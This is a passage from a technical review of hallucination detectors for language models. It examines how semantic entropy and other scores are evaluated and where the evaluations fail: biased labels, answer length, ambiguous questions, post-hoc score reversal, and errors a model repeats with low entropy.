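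They also report that a simple text-similarity measure with no access to the model scored 0.98 on HaluEval. This evidence is weaker because the measure uses the reference answer, which a real detector would not have. The published formula also gives only one number for each pair of answers, so it is unclear how the measure ranks one answer above the other.

The balance of right and wrong answers also affects how reliable a test is. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four small models. The models hallucinated on 93% of questions from TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions, 74% of questions from Google searches, and 2.5% of multiple-choice science questions. The highest AUROC for any subject, 0.93, comes from the science questions, where only 5 of the 200 answers were wrong. Ranking one of those wrong answers differently could move that figure by as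 much as 0.2.

Pooling such different sets creates a larger problem, because ranking all 600 answers only by which set each question came from would give an AUROC of 0.91. Cherif's best detector, which uses the model's rating of its own answer, reached 0.69 on the same pool. It is safer to calculate the AUROC within each set and average the results, as Farquhar and colleagues did for semantic entropy.

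### Labelling the answers

The easiest way to label an answer is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two ratios.

If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.29. At the common threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. The wrong date "1 October 1989" scores 0.67 against "1 October 1998", so it counts as correct.

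Similarity between embeddings has the same weakness, and researchers use different thresholds. In *BEACON*, a detector that combines many measures, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) accepted an answer if its similarity to the reference exceeded 0.85, while Abdaljalil and colleagues required 0.95.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) checked seven labelling methods against human judgements of 450 answers. Language models acting as judges agreed best with people. At commonly used thresholds, some of the other methods agreed no better than chance, because a badly chosen threshold can give almost every answer the same label. The best threshold also varied with the task and how wordy the answers were.

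*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much the labels affect the results by evaluating each detector twice, first with labels from ROUGE-L and then with labels from GPT-4o mini. The detectors scored two models' answers to questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The table gives average AUROCs over the three datasets for prompts without worked examples. EigenScore measures how much a model's activations vary across sampled answers.

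| Detector | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |

Perplexity had the largest single fall, from 0.852 to 0.584 with Mistral on NQ-Open. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure is relative to the lower value. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%. With Llama, three of the four averages rose under the better labels, so poor labels do not always make a detector look better than it is. Semantic entropy changed less than most of the other measures and had the highest average for both models when the judge supplied the labels.

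The researchers also had people assess 200 of Mistral's answers, and these people rejected 60% of the hallucination labels from ROUGE-L and 26% of those from the judge. These figures probably overstate the error rates on ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed. Even so, a model judge needs checking against human assessments before anyone relies on it for a new task.

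Santilli and colleagues add that the judge should not also help compute the score, since its mistakes could then affect both the score and the labels. Farquhar and colleagues came close to using one model for both tasks when they grouped answers with GPT-3.5 and labelled them with the related GPT-4.

Refusals need a rule as well. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, which rewards a detector for recognising "I don't know".

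### Answer length as a hidden cause

Random labelling errors do limited harm. Suppose that a share *a* of the answers labelled wrong are really right, a share *b* of those labelled right are really wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the score. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. The errors shrink every detector's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the best detector still ranks first.

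The result is different if something else influences both the labels and the score. Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half of each are long. Length is unrelated to correctness, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the labelling method marks every long right answer as wrong, 150 answers are labelled wrong, 100 of them long, and 50 are labelled right, all short. The AUROC of length then rises to 0.83.

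Santilli and colleagues prove that any bias shared by the uncertainty score and the correctness labels distorts the AUROC, and they found that answer length causes such a bias in practice. ROUGE-L favours short answers, and several uncertainty scores rise with length, especially those that multiply token probabilities. Across four models and four question sets, length alone was competitive with real uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but it ranked last when the labels came from model judges.

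*The Illusion of Progress* reports that answer length still helped detect hallucinations when a judge labelled the answers. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers may have been longer, or the treatment of refusals may have contributed, if refusals tend to be wordier than short factual answers. Either way, a new score should beat length on the same data. With ROUGE-L labels, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised one detector's AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964 without adding any information.

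### Questions with several right answers

Ambiguous questions can distort a test in the same way as length. Bera and colleagues note that these questions can raise semantic entropy even when the model makes no error. If the reference lists only one of several right answers, the others will be labelled as errors, and entropy will appear to have detected them.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions without making a mistake. Half the questions have four right answers each, and the model picks evenly among them. The other half have one right answer, which the model always gives. Grading against one reference answer per question labels about 75 of the right answers "wrong", and all of these have high entropy. Entropy therefore gets an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting wrong answers, even though there are none.

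If the references include every right answer, the ambiguous questions produce high entropy without errors, which lowers the AUROC instead of raising it. The lower AUROC is more realistic, because a user would see the same false alarms.

A tester can avoid the problem by using questions with one right answer, but the result then applies only to such questions. Reporting ambiguous questions separately is more informative. The POTATO questions that McCabe and colleagues used, which have many correct answers, would suit this purpose. A tester can also read a sample of the high-entropy "errors" to see whether the reference answers are too narrow.

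### Fixing the score before seeing the labels

A score's direction, settings and threshold should be fixed before the test. In Cherif's comparison, three of the six scores ranked right answers above wrong ones, and Cherif reversed those scores after seeing the labels. Reversing semantic entropy changed its AUROC from 0.473 to 0.527. With about 340 wrong and 260 right answers, the standard error is about 0.024, so neither figure is clearly different from chance.

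Cherif suggests that small models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong and vary their wording when they are right. The first claim is plausible, but varied wording should not matter if the software groups answers correctly by meaning.

The reversal made the overall result worse for one method, which checks claims against retrieved documents. Reversing the score improved this method's results on TruthfulQA but left its pooled AUROC at 0.454, when the original direction would have given 0.546.

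A larger comparison may have the same problem, though less visibly. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Its main table has more than 500 AUROCs, many close to 0.50 but none below it. Uninformative detectors should fall below 0.50 about half the time. The most likely explanation is that the software reversed a detector's scores whenever its AUROC fell below 0.50, which would make the weakest detectors look better than they are.

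Tuning a threshold on the test data also makes a detector look better than it is, particularly when the metric is F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of hallucinations caught). When hallucinations are common, flagging everything gives a high F1. Cherif reports that thresholds set on the Google questions transferred well to TruthfulQA, with an F1 of 0.85, but flagging every TruthfulQA answer would have scored 0.96. On the science questions, where hallucinations were rare, the same thresholds scored 0.06.

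### Comparing with simple baselines

Length, perplexity and the model's own assessment of its answer are baselines that take little compute. When a test pools several datasets, the dataset name should also be a baseline, as BEACON illustrates.

Bera and colleagues ran Mistral 7B about 30 times per question and extracted 31 measurements, including semantic entropy, the similarity of the sampled answers, and whether the answer stays the same when the question is paraphrased or the model reasons step by step. They trained a set of decision trees to combine these measurements into one detector. Over five random splits of the data, the combined detector averaged an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. The paper's headline improvement of 0.23 is based on its best single run, which scored 0.825 and used different tree-building software.

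The comparison is uneven because Bera and colleagues trained the combined detector on labelled examples from the same datasets but did not train the single measures. Cluster entropy, one of the single measures, had an AUROC of 0.28. Reversing its scores would have raised this to 0.72, well above the AUROC of semantic entropy.

A more serious problem is that much of the detector's result on the pooled datasets could come from recognising which dataset an answer belongs to. The seven datasets have hallucination rates from 27% to 85%, and ranking answers by their dataset's rate alone, using the numbers in the paper, gives an AUROC of 0.78. A reduced version of the detector, which needs only five runs of the model, also reaches 0.78. When the researchers trained and tested the detector within one dataset at a time, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 and averaged 0.63, though training on less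 data may explain part of that drop.

Bera and colleagues rescaled every measurement within each dataset, which should make the datasets harder to tell apart but may make them easier to tell apart by entropy. The entropy of five grouped answers has only seven possible values, and rescaling turns them into a different set of seven for each dataset. A decision tree could use those values to identify the dataset.

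Simple baselines performed well compared with semantic entropy in OpenHalDet. The table shows AUROCs averaged over up to eight question-answering datasets. SAPLMA is a 2023 probe trained on labelled answers.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Asking the model whether it is right | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
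| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Perplexity needs one answer, while semantic entropy used five. The wider results show signs of errors, since perplexity and length-normalised entropy have identical AUROCs, to two decimals of a percentage point, in five places, though they use different samples and should rarely match so closely. But the gap between semantic entropy and the trained probe is consistent enough that a few copying errors would not remove it.

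### Why semantic entropy did better in its first tests

Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79, far above most of these figures. The table compares the conditions in the later tests.

| Comparison | Answers sampled | Labels from | Semantic entropy | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Progress*, no worked examples | 10, temperature 1 | GPT-4o mini | 0.71–0.76 | Semantic entropy |
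| OpenHalDet, question answering | 5, temperature 1 | GPT-4o mini | 0.59–0.66 | Trained probes, 0.78–0.82 |
| BEACON | 5 or 20, temperature 0.7 | Embedding similarity | 0.595 | Combined detector, 0.812 |
| HalluScan | 5, temperature 0.7 | Matching reference answers | 0.527, reversed | Self-rating, 0.688 |

*The Illusion of Progress* came closest to the original test in both conditions and results. It used short factual questions and ten answers at temperature 1. Without worked examples in the prompt, semantic entropy had a higher average score than the five other detectors for both models. With five examples, perplexity scored slightly higher for Llama, at 0.784 against 0.773. Both this test and OpenHalDet used Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o mini label the answers, but semantic entropy scored 0.76 in one and 0.63 in the other, so neither the model nor the judge explains the gap.

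The questions probably explain part of it. OpenHalDet includes multiple-choice questions, which limit how much answers can differ, and questions that come with a passage containing the answer. BEACON includes yes-or-no questions and questions with no answer. Mistral consistently made up a reply to the unanswerable questions, which leaves entropy low.

The other tests also used fewer answers or a lower temperature, and they may have grouped the answers less accurately. Bera and colleagues grouped them with a small entailment model, whereas Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for full-sentence answers.

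Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's. This applies to the first papers on semantic entropy as much as to BEACON. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues propose no detector in OpenHalDet and still found semantic entropy weak. *The Illusion of Progress* did adapt a detector of its own, and it reported that the detector's AUROC on one set fell from 0.925 to 0.678 under better labels.

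Users can therefore reasonably expect an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 on short questions with one right answer, if they sample ten answers and group them well. Other tasks need their own test. In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy scored 0.51 to 0.62 on mathematics and 0.52 to 0.56 on summaries. Measuring how many words the sampled solutions shared worked better on mathematics, scoring 0.69 to 0.82. The samples evidently contained useful information, which suggests that the grouping step failed on long solutions.

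### Names and dates in long answers

Tests on whole answers do not show whether a score can locate the false part. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built the HalluEntity dataset from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They started from an existing list of true and false facts in each biography, had GPT-4o match the facts to words in the text, and corrected the results by hand. This gave 18,785 labelled units, 15% of them hallucinated.

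With probabilities from Llama 3 8B, token entropy and surprisal each had an AUROC of 0.57, while Focus reached 0.78. Focus combines entropy and surprisal, carries over scores from earlier words, and adjusts for how common each word is.

Part of that difference may come from how the dataset treats ordinary words. Its units include words such as "he" and "on", which always count as true. Focus, unlike token entropy, gives zero to any word outside a list of keywords, so it gets most of these right without assessing any fact. A test restricted to names, dates and numbers would be fairer. Token entropy did better when Obeso and colleagues scored only such entities in other texts.

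In HalluEntity, Yeh and colleagues also computed scores from the probabilities of models that had not written the text. They used 17 open models to score biographies written by ChatGPT, so the results do not show how well ChatGPT's own entropy would have detected the hallucinations. Position in the sentence is another baseline worth including, because the hallucination rate rises from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six.

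*Enoki* (2026) gives newer results on the same dataset. Models fine-tuned to find hallucinations reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.72, GPT-5.2 with a suitable prompt reached 0.78, and the paper's own method, which extracts facts and verifies them, reached 0.80. Focus looks competitive by AUROC, but Enoki has a larger area under the precision–recall curve, at 0.55 compared with 0.40 for Focus and 0.37 for GPT-5.2. Random guessing would score about 0.15. For someone who has to check every flagged name, Enoki's advantage is larger than the AUROCs suggest.

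### Retrieval, medicine and reasoning models

Many companies have a model answer from retrieved documents, where a hallucination is a claim that the documents do not support. The two comparisons that used RAGTruth, a test set for this task, disagree sharply. In OpenHalDet, perplexity scored 0.62 to 0.74, semantic entropy 0.51 to 0.61, and the best probe for each model 0.70 to 0.84. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all their methods fell between 0.43 and 0.57, including SAPLMA at 0.46. (Their own table also contains a 0.39 and a 0.78.)

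The source of the answers may explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues had each model write new answers and then labelled them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used expert labels that came with their dataset. That dataset is older than the Llama 3.3 model they tested, so they were probably reading the model's activations as it processed another model's text. The expert labels are likely to be better, but OpenHalDet is closer to how a company would use a detector.

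There is little evidence on medicine. On MedHallu, a set of medical questions with ready-made answers, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found AUROCs of 0.55 for DRIFT, 0.57 for SAPLMA and 0.50 for a probe trained to predict semantic entropy. A classifier trained on token probabilities reached 0.87, but it may have learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes wrong answers, since it scored only 0.52 on RAGTruth. In Obeso and colleagues' test on long medical answers, token entropy and semantic entropy did much worse than trained probes. None of these tests used patient records or clinicians' decisions, so a hospital could not rely on them to choose a detector.

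Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested two reasoning models, versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 70 billion parameters. On HaluBench, a mixed set of questions, DRIFT scored 0.77 and 0.87, against an average of 0.88 across all twelve models. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions among ten sampled answers, scored 0.52 and 0.64. Its scores were almost as low on ordinary models, so reasoning is probably not the cause of the low scores. The researchers did not test semantic entropy on the reasoning models.

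### Other languages and new domains

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali and 26% in Urdu. The average AUROC of probes trained separately in each language fell much less, from 0.79 in English to about 0.74 in Bengali and 0.70 in Urdu.

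For semantic entropy, accuracy on capitals typically fell four to five times as much as AUROC. That ratio somewhat overstates the detector's robustness, because accuracy can fall to zero while a useless detector still has an AUROC of 0.5. Even if the Bengali AUROC had dropped from 0.79 to 0.5, the ratio would have been 1.7.

Training only on English removed most of the benefit, and average AUROCs on the capitals questions fell to between 0.52 and 0.56 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Adding examples from every language raised them back to about 0.70. A company that serves several languages therefore needs labelled examples in each.

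Labels are also harder to get right in languages other than English. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference text. This method matched human judgments in more than 95% of English cases and more than 88% of cases in other languages, where different spellings of a translated name can make a right answer look wrong. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, rejected a common similarity measure for Arabic because it was trained mostly on English, and used GPT-4o as the judge instead.

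One study trained detectors on the internal states of six models and tested how well they transferred between English and Arabic versions of TruthfulQA. The results depended heavily on the model. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English worked as well on Arabic as one trained on Arabic, with an AUROC of 0.78 for both. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, the AUROC was 0.79 with Arabic training and 0.43 with English training. The direction of transfer also mattered. For Aya, a multilingual model, moving from English to Arabic lowered the AUROC only slightly, but moving from Arabic to English lowered it from 0.83 to 0.57.

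Alansari and colleagues also trained detectors on either an Arabic version of TruthfulQA or HalluScore, a harder set of Arabic questions, and tested them on the other. For Phi-4-mini, the detector trained on TruthfulQA had a higher AUROC on HalluScore (0.72) than the one trained on HalluScore itself (0.57). They attribute this to cleaner training examples. However, the reported F1 for Phi-4-mini on HalluScore is exactly what a detector would get by flagging all 206 test answers as hallucinations if nine of them were correct. An AUROC based on nine correct answers is too uncertain to support their explanation.

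## Errors that a model repeats with low entropy

Entropy cannot reveal an error that a model repeats every time, even in a well-designed test. New samples produce the same false answer, so the entropy stays low and the answer looks reliable.

### Two questions with the same distribution

Suppose a model is asked for the capitals of Canada and Australia. For Canada, it gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.98 and "Toronto" 0.02. For Australia, it gives "Sydney" 0.98 and "Canberra" 0.02. It is almost always right about Canada and almost always wrong about Australia, but the entropy is 0.098 nats for both questions. The Rényi entropy, the number of meanings and the probability of the leading answer are also the same.

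Any score computed only from these probabilities is the same for both questions. Taking more samples only makes the estimates of these probabilities more precise, and a threshold low enough to flag "Sydney" also flags "Ottawa". Uniform refusals pose the same problem, since their entropy is zero whether or not the model could have answered.

The argument does not apply to scores that use more than the probabilities. A probe uses activations, which can differ between the two questions, and a classifier can use the words of the answer. Asking the model whether "Sydney" is correct, or rewording the question, produces a new distribution, which may or may not reveal the error.

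Repeated errors also limit the AUROC. Suppose all the samples agree for 30% of a model's wrong answers and 60% of its right ones. Even if entropy ranked the remaining 70% of wrong answers above every right one, the AUROC could not exceed 0.79. Those wrong answers contribute 0.70. The repeated ones can only tie with the repeated right answers, which adds 0.3 × 0.6 × ½ = 0.09.

### How often models repeat an error

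In their work on diversity-oriented fine-tuning, Li and colleagues found that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of hallucinations. But at the threshold that accepts 80% of right answers, semantic entropy missed 30.3% of hallucinations on SQuAD and 33.7% on NQ-Open.

Some of these errors concern facts that the model can state correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy run and five sampled ones. They then put harmless text before each question, such as a pupil's request for help with a school project, and looked for answers that became wrong. An instruction-tuned Llama model had correctly answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride. With the added text, it answered hydrogen gas, with a probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy of almost zero.

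*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 56 prompts on base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma. Between 9% and 43% of the errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. For the base Mistral model, the share measured with semantic entropy was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions. High-certainty errors recurred under different prompts more often than randomly chosen errors did, so they are not just noise around the certainty threshold.

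These percentages cover only questions that the model can answer under another prompt, not all hallucinations, so they exclude every falsehood that the model has learned. They may also be somewhat too high, because some answers counted as errors are right. Two of the six examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* are defensible. One model called the number of different species in an area "species richness", which is the standard term, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played the part in the 2018 series, and June Lockhart, the reference answer, played it in the 1960s.

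A detector could catch errors of this kind by comparing answers across several versions of the prompt. Sampling one prompt repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, but the plain question gives the right one, so the answers should disagree. This would not help with an error that appears however the prompt is worded.

### Learned falsehoods and systematic mistakes

Training text contains errors and half-truths, and a model may learn a common misconception as firmly as a fact. In the best-known theory of hallucination, Kalai and colleagues mostly set this cause aside and prove that a model will produce errors after pretraining even if its training text contains none.

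Their proof turns the language model into a classifier. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Its test set is half valid statements and half random errors. The proof shows that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration that they expect to be small after pretraining. If the classifier misjudges 20% of statements, the model must produce errors about 40% of the time, less the two corrections. For birthdays, each person has one valid date and 364 wrong ones, so the first correction is only about 0.003.

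Errors in the training text can raise the error rate further, but the bound does not measure by how much. In an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact is any statement that the distribution of training documents can produce. A falsehood copied from those documents would therefore not count as a hallucination.

A model can also repeat an error that nobody taught it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten independent trials, it answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. Two possible answers give an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, compared with 5.90 for a uniform guess among 365 birthdays. An entropy threshold set to catch such guesses could easily miss this error.

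### Training that rewards guessing and narrows the answers

After pretraining, developers adjust a model to follow instructions and perform well on tests. Kalai and colleagues point out that most of these tests reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response.

The same scoring can also make guesses more consistent. Suppose a model gives three dates probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 that match the chances that each date is right. Sampling from this distribution scores an average of 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345 points per question, while always giving the first date scores 0.40. Training that maximised this score would push the entropy from 1.08 nats towards zero, although the model would have learned nothing about the date and would still be wrong 60% of the time.

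If each wrong answer lost a point, always giving the first date would score −0.20 on average, so the model would have an incentive to decline to answer instead. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main benchmarks are scored so that they no longer penalise expressions of uncertainty, rather than adding more hallucination tests.

By some measures, instruction-tuned models make more of their errors with high certainty than base models do. *HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token. About 20% of the errors it studied had a certainty of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral, and about 20% had a certainty of at least 0.9 in the tuned version. Measured by semantic entropy, the share of high-certainty errors rose with tuning from 11% to 23% on TriviaQA and from 20% to 31% on Natural Questions. Measured by token probability, however,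 it fell from 40% to 29% on Natural Questions, possibly because each model had its own threshold for "high certainty".

Instruction-tuned models learn from written examples and from preference training, which adjusts a model towards responses that people or other models prefer. The comparison does not separate these stages, so either could cause the change. Narrowing also does not mean that a tuned model is wrong more often. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several preference-training methods reduce hallucinations, including common misconceptions. A tuned model may therefore make fewer errors, with the remaining ones harder to detect using entropy.

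### Restoring diversity by fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tried to reverse the narrowing in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one method, they trained a model on several wordings of the same correct answer. In another, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The preferred response listed varied wordings of an answer, and the rejected one listed near-copies.

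Both methods train a model to vary its wording but not its meaning. If they work as hoped, a model that knows a fact should restate it in different words, while a model that doesn't should give different answers. The results partly support this. At the threshold that accepts 80% of correct answers, training on varied wordings cut the share of missed hallucinations on NQ-Open from about a third to 19.0%. The share fell less on SQuAD, to 22.4%.

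The table averages the published results over the three models and three question sets, except for the last column, which covers TriviaQA alone.

| Training | Average AUROC | Average accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 65% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one answer per question | 0.736 | 55% |
| Varied wordings | 0.749 | 58% |
| DPO only | 0.746 | 66% |
| Varied wordings, then DPO | 0.761 | 58% |

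Ordinary fine-tuning produced about half of the largest gain, so diversity doesn't explain all of it. Li and colleagues describe accuracy as generally stable, which is true for two of the three question sets, but it dropped on TriviaQA. That drop is also a concern, because a model that makes new, inconsistent mistakes can have a higher AUROC without becoming more useful. DPO alone looks like the safer choice because it raised the AUROC without lowering accuracy.

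### Errors that build on earlier ones

In a long answer, a model conditions each new sentence on what it has already written. If it invents a university for someone, it may then invent a degree and a supervisor to match. Researchers call this snowballing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied it in three model families, using Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or not.

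In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters made an unsupported claim 50% of the time after another unsupported claim and 29% of the time after a supported one. Chakrabarti used only these mixed answers to reduce the effect of topics that a model gets entirely wrong. Some of that effect could remain, because one part of a topic may be more obscure than another.

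Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models. The table shows the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of prompts that require long factual answers. The last two columns follow from the first two results.

| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
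| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The relative rise is largest for the largest model, mainly because that model starts from a low rate. In percentage points, the rise peaks at 4 billion parameters. The largest model is also the most accurate at the end of its answers, so the paper's title overstates the result. Similarly, the effect of one false claim on the next, measured as relative risk, grows from 1.08 to 1.71 between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, but in percentage points it stays at about 20 from 1.7 billion upwards. The evidence does show that larger models' remaining errors are more clustered.

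### Does entropy fall after the first error?

To explain why a detector might miss later errors, Chakrabarti compares the model M with a larger model O, called the oracle. For each possible next token,

δ = log p(M) − log p(O)

The average of δ over M's distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the cross-entropy between the two models minus M's entropy. Chakrabarti calls the variance of δ "risk". If M gives two tokens 0.5 each and O gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 nats and the variance is 1.21. If O also gives them 0.5 each, the divergence and variance are both zero. M's entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

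This proves that entropy does not determine the risk, but the two could still rise and fall together in practice. In Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, they did so only briefly. Both rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, but the rise in entropy halved in less than one token, while the rise in the standard deviation of δ took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve. Token entropy therefore returns almost to normal while the model still disagrees with the oracle. The oracle is only a larger language model, so disagreement with it does not prove that a claim is false.

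Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, using 25 sampled responses per prompt. For each claim, an entailment model classified each response as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score was the entropy of these three outcomes. Across four model sizes, the score was 28% to 34% lower for the 10,900 false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the 2,858 that came first in a run.

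This is weaker evidence that entropy misses these errors than it seems. Chakrabarti gives no scores for true claims, so the results do not show how many false claims a threshold would catch. The 25 responses also started from the prompt instead of continuing from the first error, so most may never have mentioned the detail in a later claim. If 24 responses are neutral and one contradicts the claim, the entropy is 0.17 nats, the average for later false claims from the 8-billion-parameter model. A low score may therefore mean that the responses rarely mention a detail, not that the model is confident about it. Questioning the model directly about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues do for biographies, would give a clearer test.

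### What a detector of confabulations leaves uncovered

Farquhar and colleagues reply to these cases that they claim to detect only confabulations. This fairly answers the charge that their method fails at its stated task, but detecting learned misconceptions, systematic mistakes and consistent guesses still requires some other method.

An error's category depends on how the model behaves rather than on what information it lacks. In the example of the three dates, training turns the model's wrong answers from confabulations into repeated errors without changing its information about the date. The share of errors that entropy can find may therefore change whenever a developer retrains the model, so a user has to measure it again.

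Filtering answers by entropy can still reduce errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a threshold accepts 80% of the right ones but misses 33.7% of the wrong ones, as on NQ-Open before fine-tuning. The user accepts 640 right answers and about 67 wrong ones, so the error rate among accepted answers is 9.5%, down from 20%. If the threshold missed only 19.0% of the wrong answers, as it did after fine-tuning, the error rate would be 5.6%. The remaining wrong answers look consistent, so taking more samples will not reveal most of them.

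### Checking the answer against evidence

Finding the remaining errors requires information from outside the model's answer distribution. ECLIPSE, a detector that Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, proposes, takes it from a document. It compares the log-probability of an answer with and without the document in the prompt:

ΔL = log p(answer | question, evidence) − log p(answer | question)

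If an answer's log-probability rises from −6 to −2 when the model is given a company's accounts, the change, ΔL, is 4, and the accounts have made the answer about 55 times more likely. If the log-probability stays at −1, ΔL is 0, and the model may be ignoring the accounts and repeating something it learned earlier. A logistic regression combines ΔL with semantic entropy and five other measurements.

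Singha paired each of 100 questions from company filings and earnings calls with a correct answer and a false one. The false answers changed a number or a name, reversed a claim or invented a detail. With GPT-3.5-turbo, ECLIPSE had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy alone.

The comparison illustrates the blindness argument but does not fairly measure entropy's performance. Singha describes calculating semantic entropy from ten new answers to each question. Each question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, so both answers get the same entropy and the AUROC has to be 0.5. The model's own errors would not be paired with true answers in this way.

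The paper's headline 92% reduction in false answers is also based on few cases. Among the 60 answers that each method rated safest, 2 were false with ECLIPSE and 26 with entropy. Singha made some of the false answers by contradicting the evidence, and acknowledges that this may inflate the result because one of the measurements penalises such contradictions. Claude 3 Haiku did not provide token probabilities, and when Singha substituted rough estimates, the AUROC fell to 0.59.

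Checks against sources have had mixed results elsewhere. Enoki's fact checks gave the best result on ChatGPT's biographies, but the document check in HalluScan was close to chance. Giving the model the evidence before it answers may help more. In Kossen and colleagues' experiment, adding a passage that contained the answer tripled the smaller Llama 2's accuracy. Neither approach protects against errors in the source.

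### Using a second model or labelled errors

A second model can reveal a repeated error if it does not make the same error. *HACK* gives some support for this approach, because the models it compared made different errors on questions they had the knowledge to answer. Shared misconceptions are harder to detect this way, since two models trained on similar text may both name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

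Chakrabarti used the larger model to intervene while the smaller one was writing. When the two disagreed strongly, the software lowered the probability of tokens whose δ was far from the average, which reduced the variance of δ but kept its average the same. In six models, this removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. For Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, the rate fell from 21.9% to 8.8%.

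Chakrabarti calls these figures a ceiling, because the best settings for each model were chosen after seeing the results. The method also runs the larger model at every step, so a developer using it could have the larger model write the answer instead. The experiment is more useful as evidence about the cause of snowballing than as a practical remedy.

Labelled examples are another source of outside information. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe on high-certainty errors and report that it prevented more of them than existing methods, by 1% to 5%. They also found that certainty-based methods performed well on hallucinations overall but poorly on this group, so a good average can hide the failure. Developers can reveal it by reporting the detection rate for low-entropy errors separately.

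## Measuring how detectable machine-written text is

A preference for probable words can make a false answer look reliable, but it also helps detectors recognise machine-written text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fast-DetectGPT* that a language model learns from the writing of many people, so its probabilities reflect what writers in general tend to put next, whereas one person writing an essay has a particular meaning in mind and often picks a word that few others would.

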